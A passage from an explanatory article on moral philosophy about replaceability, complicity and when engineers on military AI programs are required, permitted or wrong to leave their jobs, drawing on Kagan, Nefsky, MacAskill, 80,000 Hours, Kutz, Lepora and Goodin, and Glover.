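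Kagan argues that even harms that seem to have no tipping point must have one. In a case he adapts from Parfit, 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch supposedly adds too little current for the victim to notice, but all of them together cause agony. Asked whether they are in pain, the victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when all are on, so the answer must change at some switch. Anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

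In a reply published the same year, the philosopher Julia Nefsky denied that this argument rules out harms without a tipping point. The boundary between discomfort and pain is vague, so a victim's answer might change at a step where the feeling does not get worse. If so, flipping each switch could still have an expected harm of zero, and Kagan's method could not explain why doing so is wrong.

Nefsky's later paper *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* raises a dilemma for judging one person's emissions by their expected harm. If the expected harm of a single car journey is negligible, nobody has a duty to drive less. If it is large enough to outweigh the benefits of an ordinary journey, people must give up almost every journey they don't need, which seems far too strict. Nefsky thinks the duty must leave people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A similar view would suit engineers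 whose general work on a commercial model slightly helps a military program. They might have a duty to respond, for example by refusing certain tasks or objecting to the contract, without having to refuse every improvement to the model.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) also rejects Kagan's solution. One difficulty is that large supply chains contain slack, which can absorb a single customer's decision. A large company with spare staff may likewise absorb one resignation. The expected effect of the next resignation can then be much smaller than the average effect of many, which is what the supply-and-demand formula estimates.

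### MacAskill's defense of controversial careers

MacAskill makes the most developed case that replaceability can justify controversial work. He argues that it is often ethically better to take a well-paid but controversial job, such as one at an arms company, and donate much of the salary than to take a harmless, lower-paid job and donate from that. He ranks careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and does not claim that anyone must take a controversial job.

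MacAskill starts with the supposed victims. If Sophie's replacement at the petrochemical company would have caused the same emissions, her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and it makes the people who benefit from her donations better off. If everyone affected understood this, they would all ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, whose shot makes nobody worse off because the soldiers would have killed that captive anyway.

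This reasoning works only if the successor would harm the same people. MacAskill recognizes that a replacement often harms different people, as when two traders speculate on different crops. Two engineers who could each build a targeting system might also make different errors and endanger different civilians. MacAskill argues that such a job can still be acceptable if the harm is an unintended side effect and the benefits are large enough. That defense is harder to use when the purpose of the work is to harm someone.

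MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but he thinks few graduates are like George. Many have no deep commitment against the industry, and others misunderstand what their values require. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used his salary to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing the job.

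MacAskill's argument relies heavily on the donations. An engineer who takes a military AI job, spends the salary on a larger house and does exactly what another hire would have done has helped nobody else. The argument might show that the victims are no worse off, but it gives the engineer no altruistic reason to take the job.

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, this approach carries a psychological risk. Donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because others share responsibility for it. An engineer could make the same mistake by taking full credit for each safety improvement and blaming the company for everything else.

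### The later caution at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later became much more cautious. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote, concludes that taking a job with seriously harmful direct effects is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits appear larger. 80,000 Hours tentatively lists weapons development among the jobs that probably do too much harm, but says any entry on the list could easily be wrong.

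Several of the article's reasons apply even to someone who cares only about consequences. Taking a harmful job can damage a person's character and reputation, and make similar jobs more acceptable to people who won't use them to do good. Estimates of large benefits also tend to be too high, particularly when the person making them stands to gain. The article also recommends giving some weight to moral theories one doesn't hold, because experts disagree. In the survey it cites, only 24 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward consequentialism.

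The article suggests a rough test: most moral views would allow a job if its benefits are about 100 times its harms, though some people would set the figure at 10 and others at 1,000. A ratio of two to five may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. The article mentions national security as a field where a career might pass this test, because people there can sometimes prevent very large harms. But someone who serves one country's security may have to harm people in another.

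Because he has doubts about estimating replacement, Kuhn similarly warns against using replaceability as a general answer to the objection that a good end does not justify harmful work.

### Complicity

Other philosophers hold people accountable for joining in a wrong whether or not they change the result. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that intentionally taking part in a collective wrong is enough to share accountability for it. In one of his examples, the bombing of Dresden in 1945, thousands of airmen took part, and leaving out any one of them would have made almost no difference to the destruction. Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intended to do his part in what they did together.

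On this view, it is irrelevant whether someone else would do the work. An engineer who adapts a model for a surveillance program is taking part in surveillance, even if ten others would have done the same. The view applies less clearly to someone who improves a general-purpose model that the company later sells to the military, since that person may never have intended to contribute to military work. If they learn about the contract and keep working, it becomes harder for them to say they are not taking part.

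In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly someone contributes, how important the contribution is, and whether the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if it turned out to be unnecessary, as long as it might have been essential. An engineer who designs a harmful system is therefore more complicit than a colleague who maintains the office network, even though the company could replace either of them.

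Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice overall. Lepora worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, which faced this problem after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers controlled refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The organization's French section withdrew rather than help them. Other aid workers contributed to something terrible by staying, but they stayed because the refugees needed food and medicine, and patients could have died if they had left.

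Glover presses this objection against the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. He worries that people who follow it keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. He mocks an imaginary traveller in Jim's position who refuses to shoot because he has read Williams and wants to preserve his integrity, even though 19 more people die as a result. He also argues that strong moral feelings can be mistaken. An atheist who went to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, but loses no integrity by ignoring the feeling.

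This objection is weaker if the person is replaceable. If another aid agency would have treated the refugees equally well, the French doctors' withdrawal did not harm the patients. Because being replaceable makes leaving less harmful to other people as well as less useful, the no-difference argument can't show that leaving is wrong, though it may show that leaving is pointless.

### The replaceable torturer

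If replaceability were a complete excuse, it would excuse almost anything. Glover points out that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer, a gas chamber supervisor or a police torturer. Suppose a regime advertises for a torturer and gets ten competent applicants. The prisoners will suffer equally whoever gets the job, and the salary would help one applicant's family. Judged by these results alone, taking the job is permissible and even slightly good.

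Almost nobody accepts that conclusion. A consequentialist can point to side effects, such as what the work does to the torturer's character, but these seem to miss the main reason the work is wrong. MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers such as hit man and concentration camp guard from his argument. He says that a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work, that it would discredit philanthropy, and that the moral reasons against it apart from its consequences are much stronger. But a torturer can be just as replaceable as an oil engineer, so if only the engineer has an excuse, the difference must lie in what each of them does.

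Suppose one applicant would secretly inflict 10 percent less pain than the others. The prisoners would want the regime to hire him, which gives him a reason to apply that the other applicants lack. Even so, he would personally inflict 90 units of pain to spare the prisoners 10. The ratio of pain spared to pain inflicted is about 0.1, far below any figure that 80,000 Hours suggests. Oskar Schindler, whom both MacAskill and 80,000 Hours cite as an exception, ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he deliberately ran them inefficiently and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. People admire him for saving so many people, not because another manager would have made the shells.

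Ignoring replaceability entirely would also go too far. The torturers' prison has a cook and an electrician, and the state that runs it collects taxes from everyone. If every replaceable contribution to a wrong were forbidden, hardly anyone could work or shop. For distant contributions like these, it seems reasonable to ask what difference stopping would make, but the answer matters less the closer someone is to a grave wrong.

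Most jobs in a national AI program are far less harmful than torture, and many people think the work protects their country. If they are right, the people who do it need no excuse. Replaceability matters morally mainly in cases between torture and protective work, where the harm is moderate, uncertain or remote.

### Required, permitted or wrong

Saying that someone doesn't have to leave still allows them to go, unlike saying that they shouldn't leave. People who argue about resignations often treat the two as the same claim.

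Leaving is required when the work itself is seriously wrong, the person knowingly contributes to it in an important way, and staying does not protect anyone enough to justify contributing. An engineer who discovers that their project selects peaceful protesters for unlawful detention, and who cannot stop it or help the victims, should not continue just because a colleague would take over. Someone who could not feed their family or would lose the right to live in the country if they left may deserve much less blame for staying, but the work is no less wrong. A person can sometimes stop contributing by moving to another team instead of resigning.

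Leaving is permitted, but not required, in a much wider range of cases, including those where the contribution is remote, the harm is uncertain, or reasonable people disagree about whether the program does more harm than good. An engineer who concludes that military AI is a mistake may leave even if a keener successor will make the program slightly worse, just as George may refuse the laboratory job. A colleague who thinks the work is defensible may stay. A strict utilitarian would object that only the option with the better expected results is right, and that both are permitted only if those results are equal.

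Leaving is wrong when staying would prevent serious harm that a successor would not prevent, provided that staying demands only a reasonable sacrifice and does not require the person to do something gravely wrong. Suppose an engineer is the only person who understands a fault that will soon cause a system to misidentify civilians as targets, and could fix it in a week. Quitting immediately to avoid any further part in the project would put the engineer's wish to stay blameless ahead of other people's lives. The duty to stay would normally end once the engineer had fixed the fault or handed it to someone competent. A vague hope of being a good influence over the next ten years does not create a similar duty, because the benefit is much less certain and the sacrifice much greater.

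None of these verdicts settles how much to admire or blame the person. Glover distinguishes judging an act from judging someone's character, and thinks people can admire those who act on principles that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. For instance, someone can admire Rotblat for leaving Los Alamos without concluding that every colleague had a duty to follow him.
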